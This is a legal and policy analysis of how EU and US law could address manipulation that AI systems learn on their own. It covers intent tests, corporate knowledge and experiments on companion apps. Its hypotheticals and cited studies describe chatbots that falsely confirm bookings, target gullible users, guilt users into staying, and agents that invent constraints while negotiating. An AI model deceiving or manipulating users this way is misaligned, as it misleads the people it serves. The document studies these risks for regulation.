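Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It has the same requirements as the ban on manipulative techniques for significant harm and for distortion of behaviour, whether as an objective or an effect. But it doesn't mention purposeful techniques, so it avoids the puzzle about purpose. The word "exploit" may hint at an aim, though people also speak of a virus exploiting a weak immune system. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considers this ban easier to apply, and gives it priority where significant harm has occurred and the case involves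 people with these vulnerabilities.

Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities, would help with an AI system that learned to press old people into bad investments. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues singled out users who were gullible or dependent on it, and neither trait is on the list. Nor is distress, which the customer service assistants exploited. An authority could try to treat a severe addiction as a disability, or to show that an airline customer's poverty was a specific economic situation. Otherwise it would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and argue about the word "purposefully".

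### Is the ban too narrow or too vague?

In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong drew on cognitive psychology to argue that the draft ban's focus on subliminal techniques missed most of the ways algorithms can manipulate people. They also wanted the law to cover more than physical and psychological harm, including the loss of people's time and of their right to unmanipulated opinions. Legislators later expanded the ban to cover more techniques and financial harm, but lost time is still unlikely to count unless it leads to more serious harm.

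In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Gorman objected that the draft Act left its key terms undefined, and proposed definitions based on incentives, intent and covertness. They also urged legislators to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. A recommender that gradually changes what someone likes may never push them into a decision that feels foreign to them. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by including the formation of opinions and beliefs in their account of distortion. But the Act itself still does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the Court of Justice could reject the Commission's definitions.

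A deeper objection to the harm threshold is that manipulation may wrong people before they lose any money or health. If Susser and colleagues are right, the wrong lies in taking away the victim's autonomy, and the Act permits that wrong until it causes further damage. New York's law on companion chatbots takes the opposite approach for minors, because a chatbot's flattery can violate it without hurting anyone.

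One argument for a narrow ban is that a company cannot make a prohibited practice lawful with paperwork or human oversight, whereas most of the AI Act sets conditions under which companies may sell risky systems. Vague wording in such a ban could outlaw legitimate persuasion, since advertisements and doctors' pleas to stop smoking also aim to change behaviour. Recital 29 tries to protect lawful advertising and medical treatment for this reason. Another argument is that lesser harms have other remedies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the AI Act leaves in force, covers many sales tactics without requiring significant harm.

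That defence is strongest for the $12 warranty and weakest where nobody is selling anything, as when a free chatbot encourages a user's delusions. It also explains less about intent than it first appears to, because a narrow reading could exclude either trivial cases, through the harm threshold, or unintended ones, through the word "purposefully". The Commission has chosen the harm threshold, which at least excludes the least serious cases. Requiring human purpose would exclude the deadliest case along with the mildest.

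### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that they can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

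Many countries have been slow to get ready. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states. Researchers quoted in the same briefing worry that such a decentralised system will lead to uneven enforcement. In June 2026 the European Parliament postponed the dates for other important parts of the Act, according to Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026). The ban on manipulation had by then applied for 16 months.

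Denmark has moved faster than most. Its Agency for Digital Government supervises five of the eight bans in Article 5, including both of those on manipulation and exploitation, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the agency had completed its first inspections, which covered the telemarketing industry among others. Inspectors there might look for AI systems that pressure customers, but they might equally look for AI that reads employees' emotions, which is a separate prohibited practice. Bundesnetzagentur gives call centres that track their staff's anger as an example of that practice. The inspections are therefore not clear evidence that anyone has enforced the ban on manipulation.

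As of early December 2026, no authority or court appears to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a) to a manipulative system. In October, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) described two incidents under investigation as a possible first major test of the Act, which suggests there had been no major case of any kind before then.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that its own AI Office should supervise AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Marcelin presents the proposal as further centralising enforcement. It would also give the cases most likely to involve emergent manipulation to the body that wrote the guidelines.

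### Manipulation as a risk of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to matters such as public safety or democracy. These duties apply to the model itself, so an authority can act before a product has distorted someone's decision.

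OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that sets out how providers can comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

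That definition suits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that encourages one user in fifty to make a terrible decision, because "strategic" suggests a plan and "enabling" suggests that someone else will carry it out. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users reaches a large population, and companies following the code are supposed to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A company could reasonably conclude that it should test whether training has taught the model to manipulate people.

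Under Article 5, a company that ran such tests well and found nothing could cite the results as evidence of its precautions, while one that found manipulation and released the model anyway would have documented its own knowledge. A company that never tested could face a penalty for that alone. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information. The Act requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but for a missing test it would only have to show that the provider was careless about testing. It would not have to prove that anyone meant the model to manipulate people, or that the model had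 done so.

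## Can the missing intent be found in the AI system or in the company?

Researchers can test whether an AI system acted in order to deceive someone, but finding that it did would not by itself make anyone liable. The system cannot be a defendant, and a company generally intends something only if a person working for it does. But a company can learn what its system is doing, and its legal position becomes much worse if it then leaves the system running. Some scholars would ask how carefully the company acted instead of looking for intent.

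### Criminal law's definitions, applied to an algorithm

English judges usually leave jurors to decide what "intent" means, which is little help to someone examining software. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, therefore assembled definitions from cases, draft codes and textbooks. On his account, a system directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
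2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it could foresee was less likely to cause it.

A system can intend a result even if that result is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. A system also intends whatever it must bring about to reach its goal, and it "obliquely" intends any side effect that it predicts is almost certain. Someone who blows up an airliner for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but obliquely intends their deaths.

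In the booking example, the chatbot learned to tell users that their failed bookings had gone through. It could have admitted the error, and it can infer from a user's reply whether the user believes the booking exists. It is less clear whether the chatbot foresaw this belief. A language model can often predict how people will respond to a message, but training can reinforce a lie without the model predicting the user's response. If the chatbot did foresee the belief, it directly intended the deception, because it easily meets the fourth condition: admitting the error would have been less likely to mislead the user.

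The second half of the fourth condition is too broad, however. It implies that the chatbot also directly intended the user's ruined evening, since honesty would have made that less likely. By the same reasoning, someone who drives to work when they could have walked intends any crash they cause. Taken literally, the condition treats every foreseen risk as an aim, although knowingly taking a risk is closer to recklessness than to intent. Ashton included it because courts infer aims from conduct, such as firing a loaded gun at someone's head, and he acknowledges that it needs care.

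His definition of oblique intent fits the ruined evening better. A user who believes a booking exists will almost certainly turn up, so a chatbot that recognized this would obliquely intend the wasted trip. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds that an investigator can apply this definition without knowing what the system was trying to maximize.

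Ashton also defines the intent to do something later, which the American spoofing ban requires. A system has this intent if, when it places an order, it is already committed to cancelling it under certain conditions. This commitment may be easier to show for an algorithm with fixed rules than for a person. But fill-or-kill orders meet this definition too, so a court would still have to separate genuine orders from decoys.

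### A test that holds the outcome fixed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that can make this kind of distinction. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intended them to grow. In general, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed.

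Write U for the agent's score, a for the action it took, a′ for an alternative and o for the outcome. The agent intended o if, for some alternative:

expected U after a ≤ expected U after a′ with o guaranteed

Suppose the booking chatbot predicts a rating of 9 if it lies and 3 if it admits the error. Now imagine the restaurant has mistakenly sent the user a confirmation, so the user will believe the booking exists whatever the chatbot writes.

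| What is guaranteed after an honest reply | Expected rating for honesty | Did the chatbot intend it by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | – |
| The user believes the booking exists | 9 | Yes |
| The user has a ruined evening | 3 | No |

The false belief was the chatbot's reason for lying, because honesty would have scored just as well if the user had been bound to hold that belief anyway. The ruined evening was only a side effect, and Ward and colleagues deliberately leave side effects out of their definition of intent. Their account and Ashton's therefore disagree about whether the chatbot intended the harm, but can agree that it intended the deception.

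An agent can also act for several reasons, none of them enough alone. For example, users might also like a cheerful tone, and honesty might score only 6 if the belief were guaranteed, but 9 if cheering the user up were guaranteed too. Ward and colleagues then count both outcomes as intended, if no smaller set would have been enough.

Investigators rarely know the scores an AI system expects, so the paper also gives a version based on behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and check whether the system then acts differently. When a user asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get the user to seek help. Researchers could test a trading agent in a simulator by guaranteeing that its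 contracts would sell at a good price. If it then stopped posting large bids, it had probably been posting them to help sell the contracts.

The same method can show that a system does not intend what its training rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end, and the coin was not its reason for going there. The booking chatbot might likewise go on lying when no rating was at stake. Ratings would then explain why it had learned to lie, but it would not be lying to get them.

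Changing the prompt so that an outcome is already assured can mislead investigators, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Investigators who applied the test mechanically would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned the explosive. A message about the restaurant's mistaken confirmation could similarly change the booking chatbot's behaviour by alerting it to the problem.

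These definitions are useful to developers even if courts never adopt them. *Law-Following AI* (2025) discusses designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent cannot avoid spoofing without some standard for what counts as an intent to cancel an order.

### Attributing the system's intent to its owner

Even if a court accepted that the chatbot intended to deceive, nobody could prosecute it or collect damages from it. Its owner would not become an accomplice either. As Ashton points out, a person can normally be an accomplice only if someone else has committed a crime, and a chatbot legally cannot commit one.

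Some scholars would solve this by making AI systems legal persons, as corporations are. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan replies that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom authorities can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and giving it legal status would not create one.

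Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a person. In their view, legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility and has never simply described what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American statutes on electronic contracts also bind businesses to deals that their software makes, even if no human reviews them.

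Proposed rules would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the company behind the system. Courts would consider how far the system chose its own methods, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

Two experiments support the claim that AI agents behave purposefully. In 50 trials, an agent had to set up a server while files became corrupted and permissions failed. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, the researchers told one agent to keep the cost down and another to maximize revenue. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. This is close to the problem of emergent manipulation,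 because the agents came up with the deception themselves while pursuing the goals they were given.

The obvious objection is that punishment condemns wrongdoers and deters others, but a machine cannot be blamed or deterred. An AI system has no money or reputation to lose, and its owner can replace it with a copy. Gervais and Nay accept this objection for criminal law. They would not convict the system, and they would still require prosecutors to prove that a human was at fault, for example for releasing it recklessly.

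The objection is weaker in civil law, where the company pays and can retrain the system, but it is unclear what "intent" adds there. A company that must pay for a deception no employee intended is in much the same position as under strict liability, except that the court must first weigh five factors. One factor, that the system is hard to explain, is an odd sign of intent because it does not make the system more likely to have acted on purpose. Making a company bear the risk of using a system it does not understand may be fair, but that is a reason for liability without intent.

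*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses the machine's behaviour more modestly, as evidence about the people who built and used the system. It treats the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took. In the booking case, a court following this approach would look at whoever chose user ratings as the score and decided what checks to run. It would probably find carelessness more often than a plan to deceive.

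### How a company comes to know or intend something

A company has no mind, so courts attribute its employees' mental states to it. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an American company is responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and their intent counts as the company's. A narrower approach counts only the intent of senior officers.

Courts have sometimes gone further and added together what different employees know, as a federal appeals court did in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. If an engineer knows that the booking tool is failing, and a customer service worker knows that the chatbot is confirming bookings, a court might combine the two facts and find that the company knew the confirmations were false, even though neither employee did.

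In the dispute about GPT-4o, three employees said that OpenAI's tone team discussed the model's sycophancy before the release. If so, the team's members learned of it while doing their jobs, and their knowledge would probably count as the company's under the broader approach. Under the narrower approach, it would count only if it had reached senior management.

Combining what a company's employees know does not establish that the company intended to deceive. If an engineer wants high ratings and a manager wants more bookings, their aims do not combine into a plan to deceive. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, quote an appeals court's statement that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

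Peterson and Nolette, who work at a law firm that defends companies, describe two hypothetical cases. A struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximize its income without breaking the law, and the agent starts billing the government for more expensive treatments than patients received. A small trading firm gives its agent similar instructions, but the training material contains a version of the law from before the spoofing ban, so the agent concludes that spoofing is legal. Peterson and Nolette think that the people involved were negligent at worst, which is not enough for either crime. Without a guilty employee, there is no intent to attribute to the company. They expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes until legislatures act.

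Their conclusion is convincing for the first false bill but less so after several months. By then, someone at a failing hospital would presumably notice that its income had risen while its patients and treatments had not changed.

### Quoine v. B2C2

The best-known decision on a computer program's state of mind is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. A fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, leaving it with almost no offers except B2C2's. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price, far from any normal one, for when the program had no market data. Quoine's software treated this price as the going rate and automatically closed other customers' positions, which produced trades at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

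Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the other customers had made a mistake. That defence works only if the party that benefits knew of the mistake, but both sides had traded by computer, so the court looked to the programmer. It asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. It found neither, so Quoine was liable. Four judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

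The court's reasoning depended on the program being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority considered the programmer's knowledge relevant because such a program generally does only what its programmer programmed it to do.

This reasoning does not carry over to a system that learns, because nobody chooses its individual replies. That remains true even if engineers make a trained chatbot deterministic, so that it always gives the same reply to the same message. In *Quoine*, a person had picked the price and could explain why, whereas the engineers behind the booking chatbot picked a method of scoring. Asking them what they had in mind would reveal only that they wanted satisfied users.

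The court's view of when knowledge counts is more useful for emergent manipulation. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* notes that the trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract. What people learn after a program is released can therefore count, even if they never change it again.

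### Leaving the system running

A company that did not foresee manipulation at launch may learn about it later from complaints, transcripts or research. That knowledge does not change the company's state of mind about users the system has already misled. But the system keeps starting new conversations, so the knowledge applies to everyone it misleads from then on.

| What the manager of a booking chatbot does after launch | Likely state of mind about later deceptions |
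|---|---|
| Hears nothing and checks nothing | Negligence, if a reasonable manager would have checked |
| Recognizes a serious risk that this chatbot lies, and does not test it | Recklessness |
| Strongly suspects from complaints that it lies, and cancels a review to avoid finding out | Wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge |
| Reads the false confirmations and leaves the chatbot running | Knowledge |
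| Leaves it running because the false confirmations keep customers happy | Purpose |

The doctrine of wilful blindness prevents people from escaping liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Model Penal Code is somewhat stricter on defendants, because awareness of a high probability is enough unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

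Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could infer guilt when a company declines to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting. That would stretch the doctrine if the company had no particular suspicion, because it may know that chatbots sometimes deceive users without believing that its own probably does, and it may have skipped the test for reasons other than avoiding the answer. The argument is much stronger if the company has received complaints, or has run the test before and dropped it after a bad result.

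Whether knowledge counts as intent depends on the law. In English murder cases, juries may find intent if the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain, even if that was not the aim. The Model Penal Code treats purpose and knowledge as separate mental states. In a fraud suit, a manager who had read the chatbot's false confirmations would know they were false and still want customers to rely on the chatbot's confirmations. That is probably enough for fraud, but knowledge alone may not be enough for spoofing.

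A rule that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to check whether their AI systems manipulate people. A company that never collects transcripts may be merely negligent, whereas reading them might give it the knowledge the rule requires. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this problem, because it applies to people who already suspect the truth.

### Is opacity the problem?

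*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) attributes the difficulty largely to the opacity of machine learning. Bathaee calls a system a strong black box if nobody can work out how it reached a decision, even afterwards, and a weak black box if investigators can at least roughly rank the factors that mattered.

In his main example, a trading program has a single goal, profit, and access to a Twitter account. It learns to repost news articles before and after its trades, some of them false. A share it trades collapses, the program profits, and investors sue. Its creator can truthfully say that he never planned for it to post anything, and he cannot explain what the posts contributed. Bathaee argues that three kinds of legal test fail in such cases:

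- **Effect intent** concerns whether someone meant to cause a result, such as a distorted price. The creator did not know what the program would do.
- **Basis intent** concerns someone's reasons for a decision or opinion. If a bank values houses with an opaque model, it can sincerely believe the valuations without anyone being able to examine the grounds for them.
- **Gatekeeping intent** is a requirement that claimants must meet before a case can proceed, such as showing that a government meant to discriminate. The case may end before anyone examines the model.

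Opacity does more to explain why basis intent fails than why effect intent fails. Suppose engineers could read the trading program perfectly and found that it reposted false stories in order to move prices. This would reveal the program's strategy, but it would not show that the creator wanted the program to use it. A transparent model would help investors mainly by showing what the creator could have discovered, and when.

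We cannot observe a person's intent directly either. Ashton quotes the judge in an English murder trial, who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, but had to infer it from what he did and said. The test that Ward and colleagues propose similarly infers intent from behavior, and investigators can rerun an AI system under changed conditions, which they cannot do with a defendant.

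Bathaee would keep the existing tests where AI only assists a human decision. As a system becomes more autonomous and less transparent, he would make liability easier to establish and give more weight to how its owners limited and monitored it. He opposes strict liability because people cannot take precautions against behaviour they cannot foresee and small firms could not afford the risk. The concern about foreseeability is weaker for the kinds of manipulation that researchers have since described in detail.

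### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI systems do not have intentions as humans do. They warn that if liability depends on intention, people might gain immunity by using AI for conduct that would be unlawful if they did it themselves. They propose applying objective standards, such as negligence and strict liability, which compare conduct with what the law expects, regardless of what anyone was thinking.

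Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use the system. In copyright, for example, they would ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of litigating every output. Under the same approach, the booking chatbot's maker would be responsible for training it on user ratings without checking for false confirmations, and nobody would have to decide whether the chatbot foresaw what the user would believe.

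Gervais and Nay consider it misguided to say that machines cannot have intentions, and they cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of that view. The two proposals are close in practice, since both make humans and companies pay. Ayres and Balkin's is simpler because it bases liability on the real reason for it: a company exposed people to a risk it was in the best position to control.

Their approach loses the distinction between a liar and someone who made a mistake, and people reasonably think that the liar deserves a harsher penalty. An objective standard can also fail to separate honest orders from decoys in financial markets, where the two may look identical. A regulator could avoid that problem by judging how the firm tested and supervised its trading agent. It could also use Ward and colleagues' test to find out what the agent's orders were for, and treat the agent's intent as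 evidence when judging the firm.

An objective standard is the most convincing of these approaches for manipulation that nobody at the company noticed. Once someone there has noticed it, the ordinary rules on corporate knowledge work fairly well, and they can justify heavier penalties that carelessness alone would not. But where a statute requires intent, courts cannot replace that requirement with a standard of reasonable care. For example, if nobody intended to cancel a trading agent's orders, only Congress can extend the spoofing ban to the firm.

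## How can manipulation be proved by its effects?

An authority can prove manipulation by its effects if it can show what people did and what they would have done without the influence. The best evidence is usually a randomised experiment, and the company that built the system may already have run one. But an experiment can miss a large effect on a few people. Courts can overlook the same people, because they usually consider how a typical consumer would react.

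Suppose a company trains a companion app on session length, the time users spend chatting. Nobody there wants the app to make users feel guilty, but it learns that 2% of them stay longer if it tells them how lonely it will be when they leave. It sends guilt messages only to that 2%, much as the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues singled out the users it could exploit. Under a rule that does not require intent, the authority must prove that the messages changed, or were likely to change, what those users did. Some laws also require it to prove that the change was harmful.

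### How an average hides the effect

If the messages add 30 minutes a day for 2% of users and nothing for the rest, average use rises by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 minutes a day. For an app that people use for an hour a day, that is an increase of 1%. The average would rise by the same amount if every user stayed 36 seconds longer each day.

Whether a test detects the increase depends on how much use varies from person to person. As a rule of thumb, a test comparing two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if each group contains about 16σ²/d² users, where d is the difference and σ is the standard deviation, which measures that variation. Suppose σ is 40 minutes.

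| Whom the test compares | Difference to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.6 minutes | About 71,000 |
| Only users who respond to guilt | 30 minutes | About 28 |

A test on 10,000 ordinary users would therefore probably miss the effect. A company with millions of users could detect it, but the report would show only a small improvement in the score.

The test is far easier if the authority looks only at the right users. It needs 28 of them in each group, and about 1,400 ordinary users would include that many, but the authority has to know who they are. It could divide users by age, mood or time of day and look for differences, but if it checks 100 subgroups in which nothing happened, about five will show a "significant" effect by chance. The app's own messages are a better guide because they show whom it targeted.

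The authority needs to compare users who received guilt messages with people the app would have targeted but did not. Comparing them with everyone who received no such message could mislead, because the app may pick people who are already attached to it and would have stayed longer anyway. If the company kept a random control group on the old version, engineers can run the new version on that group's recorded conversations, without sending its replies, and note who would have received a guilt message. The authority can then compare those people's use with that of the users who did receive one. This works best for the first guilt message, since the two groups' conversations diverge afterwards.

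Such a comparison can prove that the messages kept the group in the app for longer, but not that a particular woman would have logged off at ten o'clock on a particular evening without them. The lack of that individual proof matters little under a ban on practices that are likely to distort decisions, but it could defeat her claim for damages.

### The average consumer in EU law

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts usually judge a practice by its likely effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A practice that would distort only the behaviour of less circumspect consumers is not unfair, as Hinrichs and De Hert explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025).

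According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post on the same case, national judges use their own judgment, rather than a statistical average, to work out how the average consumer would react. The 0.6-minute result would therefore not settle the question either way. But the company could argue that a typical adult would ignore a chatbot's complaints about loneliness, and the fact that the app left 98% of users alone would support that argument.

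In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the average consumer can have cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgment. An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Italian competition authority found that many customers thought they could not get one without the other. The authority classified this "framing" as an aggressive practice and fined the bank €4.7 million.

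The court accepted that biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, but held that a risk of bias is not enough. It must be "duly established" that the practice, in its particular circumstances, would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably observant person. The court added that framing is not automatically aggressive, because it does not in itself involve pressure, but it could still be misleading.

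The judgment helps the authority in the companion app case, since guilt messages look much more like pressure than the bank's paperwork did. The court also mentioned that people who apply for loans are normally in need, and the authority could make a similar point about people who turn to an app for company. But Hinrichs and De Hert think the threshold is rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently. An experiment showing an extra 30 minutes a day would be strong evidence of distortion, but only among the 2%.

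The authority would therefore want the court to consider the average member of a smaller group instead. Article 5(2) provides for this when a trader directs a practice at a particular group. The company could object that it offered the app to everyone and did not direct the messages at any particular group, but the authority could answer that the company's product did the targeting. Article 5(3)'s exception for vulnerable groups applies even without targeting, but its conditions are stricter. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader must have been reasonably able to foresee the effect on it. People who feel guilty easily are not necessarily ill, old or credulous. It is also unclear who must be able to identify the group. The app can pick these users out, but perhaps no person could describe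 what they have in common. The foreseeability condition also brings back a question about fault that an effects-based rule was supposed to avoid.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would widen the exception to include any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That could cover a user whose husband has just died, but it might not cover one who hates to disappoint people. The European consumer organisation BEUC wanted a more fundamental change. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online.

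### The reasonable consumer in American law

The FTC's equivalent is a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Its 1983 statement on deception adds that a practice can be deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court was reluctant to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers. By that standard, 2% of users is probably too few.

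But as in the EU, when a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The two sides would probably have the same argument about whether the company had targeted anyone. If the FTC won, the relevant audience would be the 2%, not all users.

These rules apply only if the messages are deceptive. An app that claims it will be lonely is arguably making a false statement about itself, but one that asks "Are you really leaving already?" is not. For a message like the second, the FTC would have to prove that the practice was unfair, which requires substantial injury. Its 1980 statement on unfairness lists undue influence over highly susceptible buyers as a practice that can be unfair. But under the same statement, substantial injury usually means losing money or facing a risk to health or safety, and emotional harm is not ordinarily enough.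 Thirty minutes a day might not qualify unless the user also paid for that time.

European officials seem more willing to count lost time as harm. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects the Digital Fairness Act to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their time.

### Influence tailored to one person

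Both benchmarks suit a company that shows everyone the same advertisement and cannot plan for every unusual reaction. They don't fit influence tailored to one person very well. When software chooses a message for one user because that user responds to it, the difficulty of planning for unusual reactions is a much weaker reason to protect the company.

In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission recognises the problem and suggests that a court could assess highly personalised practices from the perspective of the single person who received the message. The guidance does not bind courts. The law firm Wiggin (2022) notes that vulnerability under the directive is "dynamic and situational". A user could therefore be vulnerable late at night after an argument, but not the next morning.

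If a court took a benchmark of one person literally, the imagined consumer would share every trait of the real user, including a tendency to give in to guilt. Any message that worked on the real user would then work on the imagined consumer too, so the court could no longer separate pressure from good advice that persuaded the user. It could avoid this by considering the user's circumstances, such as loneliness or grief, and then asking whether the message gave someone in that position a reason to stay or only made leaving painful.

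An experiment can sometimes measure the effect on one person. Each evening, the app could send either a neutral goodbye or a guilt message, chosen at random. If one user's evenings vary as much as different users do, about 28 evenings of each kind would be enough to detect a 30-minute difference. The result would be less reliable if one evening's message still affected the user the next evening. An app that keeps experimenting with its replies may already have produced much of this evidence.

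### What happens when users say goodbye

Researchers outside the industry have measured tactics close to the ones in this example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times for each app and classified the 1,200 replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

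They then tested in an experiment whether such replies work. After chatting with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
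| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, even when the chatbot begged, and neither did enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained why people sent more messages after all five replies. Guilt might matter more to someone who has used an app for months, but an authority should not assume that a message works by causing the emotion it appeals to.

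People also varied widely around the averages. The standard deviation for the begging reply was 91 seconds, more than twice the average, which suggests that most people left quickly and a few stayed for minutes. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated it. Begging and grabbing made them more inclined to give up the app, criticise it to others and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint, which had been the most effective tactic, had none of these effects, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. An authority that waits for complaints may therefore detect clumsy manipulation but miss more effective kinds.

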